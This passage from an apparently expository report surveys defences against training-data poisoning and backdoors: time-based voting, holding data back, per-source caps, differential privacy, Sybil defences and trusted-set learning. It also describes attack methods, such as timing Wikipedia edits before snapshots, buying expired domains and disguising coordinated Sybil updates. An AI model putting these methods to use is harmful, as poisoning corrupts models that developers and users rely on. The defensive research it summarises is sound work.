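Their defence, temporal aggregation, uses a vote among models as Deep Partition Aggregation does, but divides the data by date instead of by a hash. At the end of each period, such as a month, the defender trains one new base model on the data from the last n periods. The latest k base models vote on each prediction. With n = 2 and k = 5, the vote at the end of June includes models trained on January and February, February and March, and so on up to May and June. A month later, a new model replaces the oldest. The defender reuses the other four, so each update takes only one training run, which a developer who updates every month would need anyway.

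An attack with an earliness of τ periods can affect only the τ newest models. In the worst case they all vote for the strongest rival label. The prediction survives if, among the k − τ older models, the winning label leads every rival by at least τ votes. If a and b are the votes for the winner and a rival among those older models, the condition is

a ≥ b + τ,

with 1 added to the right-hand side if the rival would win a tie.

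If k = 24 and n = 1, each of the 24 voting models is trained on a single month. Suppose 20 of them predict the right label and the four oldest predict a rival. An attacker who has been active for the last eight months can't have affected the 16 older models, which split 12 to 4 in favour of the right label. The eight newest could all switch to the rival, making the vote a 12 to 12 tie. With nine poisoned months, the rival could win 13 to 11. The certificate is therefore eight months if the right label wins ties and seven if it doesn't.

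The order of the votes matters too. If the four models that chose the rival were the newest instead of the oldest, the attacker would gain nothing by poisoning them, and the same 20 to 4 vote would tolerate 12 months of poisoning.

For duration, the certificate must hold for the worst stretch of consecutive months, because an attack could have begun at any time and may have ended long ago. Each month's data goes into n base models, so an attack lasting τ months can reach τ + n − 1 of them. In the example, where the four oldest models choose the rival, the answer stays the same if up to eight models switch. The certificate therefore covers attacks of up to eight months if n is 1, six months if n is 3 and three months if n is 6. If n is 9, a single poisoned month reaches nine models and can change the answer.

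A larger n gives each model more data but weakens the protection against long attacks. It does not change the earliness condition, because a model trained before the attack began contains no poison from it, however many earlier months the model covers.

### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on headlines from the news site HuffPost, where the publisher sets the date and a contributor cannot change it. The task was to predict which of 41 categories a headline belonged to. The set contained 191,939 headlines published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. They used the first 36 months only for training and the remaining 91,329 headlines for testing. They classified each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months, as a service that updates its model monthly would.

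The baseline, a single model trained on the latest month alone, was right 54.09% of the time. The paper tested 20 combinations of n and k. With n = 1 and k = 24, the vote lost little accuracy, and what the paper calls a "sizable share" of the test headlines, relative to the baseline, had certificates against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months ahead or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The duration figures are lower because the attacker can choose the most damaging months to be active, whereas an attack of limited earliness has to fall in the most recent months.

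These certificates are close to the maximum. Even a unanimous vote of 24 models can tolerate only 12 months of poisoning, so tolerating two years would take at least 48 monthly models. Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees from votes on data they assumed to be clean, and did not run attacks. As with Ghitu and Wicker's fine-tuned ensemble, the guarantees don't cover the shared pretrained model. Here that model was RoBERTa, a language model that turned each headline into 768 numbers. The monthly models were simple linear classifiers trained on those numbers.

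### Attackers who outlast the vote

A patient attacker can get past temporal aggregation. If 24 monthly models vote, an attacker who successfully poisons 13 months of data can decide any prediction, and after 24 months every model may carry the same backdoor. The votes would then look unanimous, as they do when an attacker has reached every partition in Deep Partition Aggregation.

This needs little poison. If 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each monthly model, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an attacker would need 3,250 documents over 13 months, or about eight a day. Posting a million documents in one month would achieve less. The method therefore protects better against bursts than against a steady trickle. With n = 1, the vote also certifies against a limited number of poisoned samples, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, but that number is only eight in the example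 above. Nine samples, one a month, could in principle exceed both the month limit and the sample limit.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. A year's wait might defeat someone who wants to influence an election in the spring or damage a product before its launch. A government that runs propaganda sites permanently has no such deadline, and may have started before the developer collected any data.

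Even a patient attacker has to keep adding poison, because once the poisoning stops, a clean model replaces a poisoned one every month. With n = 1, the clean models outvote the poisoned ones after 13 months. If a developer instead retrains one model on all the data it has ever collected, old poison stays in the training set. Wang and Feizi also suggest that long attacks give filters more data to use. And if a developer can trace and reverse an attack soon after it succeeds, the attacker has to start another long campaign. Both advantages depend on someone noticing the attack, and the vote doesn't help with that.

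### When attackers can get old dates

The assumption about timestamps is much less safe on the open web than in HuffPost's archive, because whoever runs a web page also writes the date on it. The owner can rewrite a 2015 article and keep the old date.

Attackers can also buy control of old pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image collections that consist of captions and web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Gathering the addresses for COYO-700M, a collection of about 750 million images, took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs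 of this attack on two other collections and found none.

A developer who dates each picture by when its address entered the list would treat the attacker's pictures as old. The attacker could then affect every base model in the vote within a day, and the certificates for earliness and duration would be worthless. It is safer to date each picture by when the developer's own crawler first saved that exact content, and to train on the saved copy. Any later change to the page then counts as new data. However, if a developer starts such an archive today, everything in the first collection has the same date, and it takes two years to build up a vote of 24 monthly models.

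### What older models don't know

A high tolerance also requires the defender to give votes to old models, which may be out of date. The table shows how much this can matter for the headline data by comparing models trained on only the latest month with models trained on the latest 12 months.

| Category | Latest month | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
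| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

The average barely changes, but the effect differs widely between categories. Travel headlines look much the same from year to year, so more data helps. For world news, adding older headlines cut accuracy by more than half. These figures come from mixing old and new data in one model, which differs from letting old models vote. Wang and Feizi found that increasing k only mildly affected overall accuracy. Still, most categories were active in only some months, and a model that has never seen a category cannot vote for it.

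The same thing would happen with facts. Suppose a country changes its capital, and 24 monthly models vote on what the capital is. In the first month, only one of them has been trained on text about the change. The new answer may need a year to win the vote, as would a false claim that an attacker began spreading on the same day. Temporal aggregation resists new information, whether true or false, so it suits tasks whose answers change slowly.

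### Holding new data back

A developer could also wait a few months before training on the data it collects. If a model trains only on data at least three months old, an attack that began within the last three months cannot have affected it. This needs no vote and no additional models. But the model's data is always at least three months out of date, and the delay only postpones the effect of a continuing attack unless someone finds and removes the poison during the wait.

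Wikipedia editors often undo malicious edits, but developers usually train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces on a regular schedule. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a malicious edit just before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if an editor undid it minutes later. An attacker could poison an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

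"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes that Wikipedia freeze each article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. The moderators must be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. The paper estimates that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The estimate only counts edits that somebody eventually reversed, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Attackers can also pick quiet articles or languages with few moderators, and make changes that look reasonable to a human reader.

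Longer waits bring much smaller gains. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles that Wikipedia's editors had found and deleted, and measured the time between a trusted editor's first check of each hoax and someone flagging it. Waiting works like a filter whose catch rate r rises with time, so the formula K / (1 − r) applies here too. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have to submit for 250 to survive, if editors caught poisoned documents at the same rate as these hoaxes.

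| Wait | Hoaxes not yet flagged | Documents to submit |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10% | 2,500 |
| One day | 8% | 3,125 |
| One week | 6% | about 4,200 |
| One month | 4% | 6,250 |
| One year | about 1% | about 25,000 |

On average, an attacker has to write ten Wikipedia hoaxes for one to survive its first hour, and a hundred for one to survive a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. One article, about an invented war called the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

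Even these figures are probably too favourable to the defender. They include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, and Wikipedia's editors check 95% of new articles within a day, while most of the web has no such editors. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has no trusted curator who could detect malicious changes.

Programmers already use delays against malicious software. Many programs automatically install new versions of packages written by strangers, and an attacker who takes over a package can publish a harmful version. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates to programmers, now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, unless the update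 fixes a security problem. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that people usually catch malicious versions of popular packages within hours.

One objection to this practice applies even more strongly to training data. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting works only because other people install the harmful version right away, suffer the damage and raise the alarm. If everyone waited, there would be fewer victims to notice anything, although security researchers and automated scanners could still examine new releases.

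Poisoned text does harm only once someone trains a model on it, and the harm from a backdoor may not show until someone uses the trigger. A developer who holds data back therefore can't count on early victims to reveal the poison. Someone has to search for it during the wait, and if the search misses it, the developer has only postponed the attack.

### Attacks with no end date

Few researchers have followed up the idea of limiting an attack by time. The closest work is *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), which studies a model that updates after every new data point. Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned point accordingly, with no limit on how long this continues, whereas Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons the dataset once, before training. They do assume that each new point has a fixed probability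 ε of being poisoned, and that the poison must come from a permitted range, for example because the developer rejects extreme values.

Their simplest case is a program that estimates an average. When a new value z arrives, the program moves its estimate θ a small step towards it:

θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the true average is 0, values must lie between −10 and 10, and 2% of them are poisoned. An attacker who always submits 10 pulls the estimate to 0.2 on average in the long run. Continuing for another ten years doesn't move it any further, because the influence of old values fades as new ones arrive.

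The developer can reduce the damage by also pulling the estimate towards zero at every step (regularisation). If this pull has strength σ, the long-run average is divided by 1 + σ. With σ = 0.25, the attacker's 0.2 falls to 0.16, but on clean data a true average of 5 would come out as 4. Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the long-run damage from any strategy the attacker might use, and choose settings that balance this limit against accuracy on clean data. So far they have shown how to compute this limit only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes.

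This kind of guarantee would hold against an attacker who outlasts any voting window. But it depends on ε staying fixed, and an attacker can raise ε by opening more accounts on a service with open registration.

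## Capping the influence of each source

A developer can limit how much each source influences the model, where a source is the person, account, organisation or website that a sample came from. If one account can shift the model only by a small, fixed amount, submitting ten million samples gives it little more influence than submitting ten. An attacker who wants more influence then has to acquire new accounts or websites instead of just writing more text.

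### Raters who earn their influence

Recommender systems, which suggest products or news stories based on other people's ratings, faced this problem early. Van Roy and Yan explain that a vendor can create several online identities and use each to rate his own product highly and his competitors' products poorly. In 2002, someone manipulated Amazon's system so that it recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist.

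*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes that raters should earn influence by improving the recommendations. Each rating of a film changes the system's prediction of how much a given user will like the film. Once that user has rated it, the system calculates whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate. It keeps a running total of these gains and losses for each rater. On the next film, it limits the rater's effect so that the rating can do no more harm than the credit the rater has earned so far plus a small constant, c/n.

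Here n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand, and c is the total damage its operator will accept. If n is 1,000 and c is 1, a new rater can add at most 0.001 to the system's error. A rater who has already reduced the error by 0.5 could add up to 0.501, again for net damage of 0.001. A thousand fake identities can therefore do net damage of at most 1, however many ratings they submit. The proof needs no assumption about how many other raters are honest, but it covers only immediate damage, and an attacker might still use one rating to distort later predictions.

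The limit also makes the system ignore useful ratings from honest newcomers. In a later summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami report that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). With c at 1, preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand only doubles this bound. They also proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose about as much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from someone guessing at random. A system that guards against an unlimited number of fake identities therefore has to ignore every rater.

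*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) allows an unlimited number of fake identities over time, as long as no more than M of them vote on any one item. It is meant for items that are either good or bad, such as news stories on the website Digg. For each reader, it keeps a trust score for every voter, which starts at zero. If the voters for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, it can recommend that story. If no story reaches 1, it picks one at random.

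When a randomly picked story turns out to be good, the voters who had no trust share 0.5 between them, and then the trust of everyone who voted for the story doubles. When a recommended story turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust. Nobody gains trust from a good story that had already reached 1, so fake identities can't gain trust by voting for stories the system would have recommended anyway.

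An attacker can still slow down honest voters by crowding them out. If ten billion fake identities vote for the same good story as an honest person, her share of the 0.5 is tiny. But her trust doubles each time, so she needs only about 35 doublings to reach 1 on her own, compared with 11 if there were a thousand fakes.

This is why the number of bad recommendations grows no faster than D × log M. D is the smallest number of honest, like-minded users whose votes cover a large share of the good stories, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In a year of votes from Digg, D was below five even when only one user in a hundred shared the reader's taste. With up to ten billion fake voters on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. That share fell to about 4% if the reader had used the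 system for a month before the attack began.

This does not contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because log M still grows without limit if M does. To keep M finite, Yu and colleagues would require every identity to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once the votes on a story pass a threshold such as a billion. Casting ten billion votes would then take about a million hijacked computers.

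Both methods depend on feedback that a model developer rarely has. A reader soon knows whether a news story was worth reading, but a developer can't easily tell which of a model's answers a particular document improved. Since a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, an attacker could earn credit with thousands of helpful samples and lose none of it for the poisoned ones. For training data, the developer needs a cap that doesn't require judging whose contributions were good.

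### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, provides such a cap. The developer first chooses a unit of data to protect, such as one sample. For any set of possible trained models, changing one unit then multiplies the probability of getting a model from that set by at most e^ε. (Here ε is a privacy setting that the developer chooses, not the share of poisoned data as in the previous section.) Changing m units can apply the factor m times, so the limit becomes

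e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(mε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on clean data has a one in a thousand chance of producing a model with some harmful behaviour. Ten poisoned samples can multiply this chance by at most e^1, or about 2.7, which keeps it below 0.3%. At 70 samples, the upper limit on the chance passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer protects against this behaviour. At 250 samples, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion.

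Developers usually train a model like this with DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, the developer computes the gradient, which determines how that example would change the parameters. The developer shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit, then adds the gradients together, mixes in random noise and updates the model. Shortening the gradients limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise hides much of the remaining influence.

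*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on poisoning from this. If J is the average distance between a model trained on clean data and what the attacker wants, an attacker who changes k samples can't reduce that distance below e^(−kε) × J. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes at least ln(10)/ε samples, so at least 24 if ε is 0.1 and three if ε is 1.

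They then attacked small private models, assuming that the attacker knew the training data and the learning method but not the random noise. One model used medical measurements from 310 orthopaedic patients to detect abnormal spines. With ε at 0.1, the attack pushed it towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. Another model predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines, with ε at 1. Altering 100 of the samples moved its prediction for one of the worst wines towards the top score. In a test on 317 artificial data points, poisoning ten achieved little, but the attacks became more effective as the number rose from 20 to 100.

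The attacks generally fell short of the theoretical limit. Differential privacy may therefore protect better in practice than the proof guarantees, though Ma and colleagues point out that someone might find better attacks.

For a large language model, the guarantee is weak and expensive. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, which was the largest openly released language model pretrained with differential privacy when it came out. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. Leaving aside a very small extra allowance in the guarantee, one poisoned sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4, and ten can multiply it by up to 485 million. Repeated sequences count separately, and the developers included some documents up to seven times, so a single poisoned document could count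 as several sequences.

VaultGemma was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. It scored 11.24 compared with 39.75 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 39.09 compared with 61.04 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Sinha and colleagues judge it to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The private training was meant to prevent memorisation, and they detected no memorised training text in the model's output, but the privacy guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor planted with 250 documents.

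### Making the source the protected unit

The limit on an attacker is tighter if the protected unit is everything one source has contributed. With ε at 0.1 per source, a single account can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11, even if it submits a million samples. An attacker then needs at least ten accounts, instead of ten samples, to reach a factor of 2.7. Researchers developed this approach, called user-level privacy, because people who contribute many samples would otherwise get weaker protection than people who contribute one.

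*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of achieving user-level differential privacy. In the first, the developer keeps at most k samples from each user and adds enough noise to mask the combined effect of all k. In the second, the developer draws a batch of users instead of a batch of samples, averages the gradients of each user's samples, and shortens any average that exceeds a fixed length. The second method puts the same limit on the influence of a user with a thousand samples in the batch as on that of a user with one.

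In real datasets, some sources contribute far more than others. Chua and colleagues used a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, in which the median sender had two emails in the training set and the most prolific had 5,049. Without a cap, the first method would need enough noise to hide all 5,049, while a cap would leave most of that sender's emails unused.

The table shows how much this protection worsened the performance of GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million parameters, when they fine-tuned it on up to ten samples from each source. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

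| Data | Protected source | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 19.53 | 28.51 | 35.23 |
| Book summaries | Book | 25.62 | 27.00 | 27.31 |

Performance fell modestly for the book summaries and severely for the emails, yet these values of ε still give little protection against poisoning. At ε = 8, one hostile source can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 2,981. At ε = 1, ten sources can multiply it by up to about 22,000. A useful guarantee against ten hostile accounts requires ε nearer 0.1, and therefore more noise than in any of these tests.

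In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact privacy guarantee for the method that samples individual examples. Under the older, more general calculation, ε grew exponentially with the number of samples allowed per user. Under the exact one, it grows nearly linearly, so the developer can add much less noise for the same guarantee. In experiments with a model of 350 million parameters, sampling whole users usually worked better than sampling individual examples, particularly if each user's samples were diverse.

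Ganesh and Charles (2025) summarize this work in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* and report that both methods improved on the pretrained model. For the method that samples individual examples, they recommend capping each user at the median number of samples per user. This makes private fine-tuning practical for at least some tasks, but as with VaultGemma, the experiments were about privacy, not attackers.

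Sources of text are also harder to separate in practice than in the mathematics. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that correlated texts make privacy guarantees harder to calculate. If fifty honest websites copy a poisoned article, the attacker has reached fifty sources while controlling only one.

### Voting by source and capping each domain

A developer can apply the same idea to partition voting by hashing the name of the source instead of the sample. Everything from one source then goes to the same base model, so the source can change only one vote, regardless of how much it submits. In the earlier traffic-sign example, the certificate would cover 220 hostile sources instead of 220 changed samples. A source that rewrites all its old pages would still change only one vote, because its name still hashes to the same partition.

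The partitions would be very uneven, however. A large encyclopedia would fill one by itself, so only one of the 1,000 models would learn from it. The developer could split the encyclopedia by contributor, but would then have to trust that the contributors are really different people.

A simpler measure, which also works for a single model, is to limit the number of documents taken from each web domain. With a cap of d documents per domain, getting K poisoned documents past a filter that catches a share r takes about

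K / ((1 − r) × d)

domains. The table uses the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments and assumes, for illustration, that a domain costs $10. It also assumes that the developer draws the d documents before filtering, so a page that the filter removes still uses up part of the domain's allowance.

| Documents allowed per domain | Domains needed without a filter | Domains needed if a filter catches 99% |
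|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 ($30) | 250 ($2,500) |
| 10 | 25 ($250) | 2,500 ($25,000) |
| 1 | 250 ($2,500) | 25,000 ($250,000) |

A cap and a filter each make the other more effective. A filter alone only forces the attacker to produce more text, which costs almost nothing, but with a cap, every rejected document also counts toward the limit for a domain that the attacker had to buy. However, a cap of ten documents per domain would discard nearly everything from newspapers, scientific archives and other large sites. Developers would want to exempt these, and attackers could then concentrate on exempt sites that accept contributions from the public, such as Wikipedia. On a site that hosts millions of blogs, the developer would have to cap each blog or account instead of the whole domain.

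### Sybil identities

All these defences assume that the attacker can't get many sources. Sybil identities, which are seemingly independent accounts or sites that one attacker runs, break this assumption. *A Quick Survey of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Boshmaf, 2012) credits John Douceur with the term and calls such attacks inherently hard to solve.

Douceur argued in 2002 that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't reliably stop one attacker from posing as many participants, known as Sybil identities. Strangers on a network can show that they are separate only by showing that they have separate resources, for example by each solving a computing puzzle at the same moment. An attacker with as much computing power as a hundred ordinary participants can then pass for a hundred people. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse one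 computer for any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails once there are enough Sybil identities to vouch for more.

DSybil can tolerate many fake voters because its losses grow with the logarithm of their number. Voting by source is more vulnerable to added sources. An ensemble of 1,000 models can tolerate at most about 500 hostile sources, and an attacker who can afford twice as many sources can corrupt up to twice as many models. With differential privacy, doubling the number of hostile sources squares the factor by which the attacker can raise an outcome's probability.

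The protection from a cap therefore depends on how much each new domain or account costs. An attacker would pay $5,000 for 500 domains at $10 each, but only $50 for 500 accounts at ten cents each. Established domains can be cheap too, as the expired ones in COYO-700M were. A cap on images per domain would have reduced the number of images a buyer could control for the same money, but an old domain's history still makes it look like an ordinary source.

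It is hard to deter fake accounts without driving away honest contributors. Yu and colleagues review the usual methods. Checking passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and scares people off. Text-message codes fail if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts. Attackers can copy CAPTCHAs onto their own websites and have visitors solve them. Fees undermine the openness that makes these services popular.

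Other defences use the social network between users, on the theory that an attacker can create many fake accounts (Sybils) but can't easily persuade real people to befriend them. If there are g friendships between honest and malicious accounts, the best such methods can still accept about g Sybils. Yu and colleagues point out that this may be too many. If each user has ten friends and the attacker takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts, g is about 1% of the number of honest users, which is as many as the honest users who vote on a typical item.

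### Looking for accounts that act alike

A developer can look for groups of participants that behave alike instead of counting identities. FoolsGold, which Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh introduced in 2018, does this for federated learning. There, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only proposed changes to the model, which a central server combines. FoolsGold adds up each participant's past changes and compares the directions of these totals. If several totals point in almost the same direction, the server gives those participants' changes less weight.

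Sybil identities share a goal, so their updates are more alike than those of honest participants, who have different data. If the server gives less weight to participants with similar updates, adding more identical Sybil identities doesn't help the attacker, and the server doesn't need to estimate how many there are. But similarity doesn't reveal an attacker who uses only one identity, and the server can mistakenly reduce the weight of honest participants with similar data.

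An attacker can also hide the fact that its Sybil identities are working together. Suppose it wants to move two parameters by (2, 0). If two identities each send (1, 0), their updates are identical. If they send (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the updates look very different but still add up to (2, 0). FoolsGold makes this harder by giving more weight to the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions, and limiting the size of each change would help too. Even with both defenses, the attacker can still coordinate what the identities send.

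Web text offers similar clues, such as shared phrases or a group of sites that all began publishing in the same week. But honest sites also share text, as when hundreds of newspapers print the same agency report, and an attacker can use a language model to rewrite one false claim in a thousand styles. So similar wording is probably a poor guide to who controls a site.

### Proving that each account belongs to a different person

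A stricter approach is to give each person only one identity. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let people prove to an online service that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use a cryptographic proof to open an account. The service sees the same pseudonym on each visit, so it can refuse that person a second account. Each service sees a different pseudonym, which is meant to stop services from combining their records.

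For a company that trains on its users' conversations, this would turn a cap per account into a cap per person. An attacker who needed 500 sources would have to recruit 500 people, or buy or steal their credentials. That is much harder to do quietly than opening 500 accounts, though some people would probably sell a credential they didn't otherwise use.

One privacy objection is that the issuer has to examine identity documents or biometric data, such as iris scans, to make sure that nobody gets two credentials. A leak of iris scans would be permanent because people can't change their eyes. A badly designed system could also let issuers and services work together to trace what someone wrote. Even if the cryptography is sound, people who depend on anonymity, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, may not trust the system. People without documents could lose access to services, and the issuer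 could exclude people deliberately.

Such a scheme wouldn't cover most pretraining data, because web pages don't come with proof that a separate person wrote each one. Cryptographic signatures could confirm which site published a page, but not whether one attacker owns many sites. Credentials would also do little against a government that issues them, since it could give its propaganda staff as many as they needed.

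## Learning from a small trusted set when most of the data may be hostile

Voting fails once the attacker controls about half of the base models, whether by poisoning samples, months or sources. An attacker who can keep adding data may eventually supply most of it, and then no method can reliably find the right answer from that data alone.

Suppose a company wants to know how many hours a phone battery lasts on average, and collects 1,000 reports from strangers. It finds 200 reports around each of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 hours. One cluster contains the honest reports, and an attacker invented the other four, copying the spread of the honest one. Any of the five could be the honest cluster, and the company would see the same 1,000 reports in each case, so any number it chooses will be wrong in at least four of the five cases. The mean and the median are both 12 hours, but the attacker decided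 which cluster would be in the middle. Collecting more reports from the same mixture would make all five clusters larger without showing which one is honest.

If more than half of the reports are honest, the attacker can't build a false cluster as large as the true one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proves that a single accurate estimate is possible when at least 51% of the data is honest, and proposes two weaker goals for when the honest share is smaller.

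### A list of candidates instead of one answer

A list-decodable learning method returns several candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. For the batteries, the list would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 hours. In the semi-verified model, the defender also has a few trusted samples and uses them to choose from the list. If the company tests three phones itself and they last between 15 and 17 hours, it can pick 16.

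The length of the list depends on the honest share of the data, α. With the remaining 1 − α, an attacker can build at most 1/α − 1 false clusters as large as the honest one, so there are at most 1/α candidates including the honest one. Real clusters overlap, but Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, sketch an argument that this hardly matters when the candidates are far apart. Each plausible candidate needs a share α of the data around it, and at least half of that data lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each candidate therefore has at least α/2 of the data to itself, so there can be at most 2/α candidates.

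Charikar and colleagues' algorithm finds the candidates by first giving every data point its own estimate of the answer, while requiring all the estimates to lie inside one small ellipse. Hostile points can then affect honest points' estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and the algorithm removes points that stretch it a lot. It then groups the remaining estimates, repeats the process within each group and reports one candidate per group. Hostile samples that resemble the honest ones do little damage, and the algorithm can easily separate those that pull hard towards a false answer.

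For estimating an average, the guarantee needs two assumptions about the honest data. The honest samples must be independent draws from one distribution, whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. There must also be at least as many honest samples as there are numbers in each sample. The hostile samples can be anything, and the attacker may look at the honest ones first. With high probability, the list then has on the order of 1/α candidates, and the best of them is within about

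σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average, up to a constant factor. The table works this out for a developer with one million honest samples, leaving out the constants.

| Honest share (α) | Hostile samples | Candidates | Error, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 million | 5 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 9 million | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 99 million | 100 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 999 million | 1,000 | 87 |

The results worsen gradually as the honest share shrinks, with no sudden change at one half or below. Each time the attacker makes the honest share ten times smaller, the list becomes ten times longer and the error about four times larger. But the defender has to choose a value of α in advance. If it prepares for 1% and the attacker pushes the honest share down to 0.5%, the guarantee no longer holds, and the right answer may be missing from the list.

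If σ is the ordinary variation in battery life between phones, an estimate of the average that is off by 23σ would be useless. An estimate with the same error can be useful when each sample consists of many numbers. With a million numbers per sample, each with variance σ², a single honest sample typically lies about 1,000σ from the average, so an estimate within 23σ is far better than picking one honest sample.

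A longer list can contain a more accurate candidate, but the cost is extreme. Chen and colleagues assume that the honest data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction. They show that getting within a distance ε of the true average takes a list of about

exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, again up to a constant (in the exponent), and that no method can do with fewer. With α at 1% and ε at 1, this comes to about 1.6 billion candidates if the constant is 1. Their algorithm may also need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so it is practical only when neither α nor ε is very small.

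### Choosing with trusted samples

Choosing from even a long list of candidates takes few trusted samples. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log(m) of them to be enough for m candidates. If each trusted sample has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate, 14 samples leave less than a 1% chance that any of the 99 wrong candidates in a list of 100 survives. With 1,000 candidates, 18 samples do about as well. An attacker who adds ten times as much data therefore forces the defender to check only about four more samples, although the best candidate gets worse.

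A small trusted set also helps with crowdsourced labels. In *A Data Prism (2017)*, a crowd answers a large set of yes-or-no questions, each worker sees a random selection, and only some of the workers are reliable. The number of verified answers the defender needs depends on the share of reliable workers and the accuracy the defender wants, but not on the number of questions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd (2021)* gives a similar guarantee for learning a threshold, such as the score above which a comment counts as abusive, when most workers are hostile and the rest make random mistakes.

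These results seem to escape the Lethal Dose Conjecture's limit of about N/n poisoned samples, but they rely on trusted samples that the attacker can't touch, and their guarantees are weaker. They are also far from covering language models, because the general theorem of Charikar and colleagues applies only to convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Even for an ordinary linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues note that their bound guarantees almost nothing, because a model that ignores the input and gives both answers equal probability already satisfies it.

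Backdoors are a further problem because the guarantee concerns average error on honest data, and a backdoor may barely affect that error. To detect a backdoor, the defender would need trusted samples that happen to include the trigger.

### Trusted data in federated learning

Researchers have tested trusted sets most directly in federated learning, where participants send a server proposed changes to the model instead of their data. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small, clean "root dataset", usually 100 examples. In every round, the server computes its own change to the model from the root dataset alone and compares the participants' proposals with it.

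The server gives each proposal a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between that proposal and the server's own, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It sets negative scores to zero, so it ignores proposals that point the opposite way. It then rescales the remaining proposals to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

For example, suppose the server's own change to two parameters, computed from the root dataset, is (1, 0). An honest participant proposes (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8. An attacker proposes (30, −40), which scores 0.6 and which the server shrinks to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is (0.71, 0). The attacker gained nothing from sending a large change, and the first parameter moves in the same direction as in the server's change. But the attacker has cancelled the honest participant's change to the second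 parameter, which the server's own change left alone.

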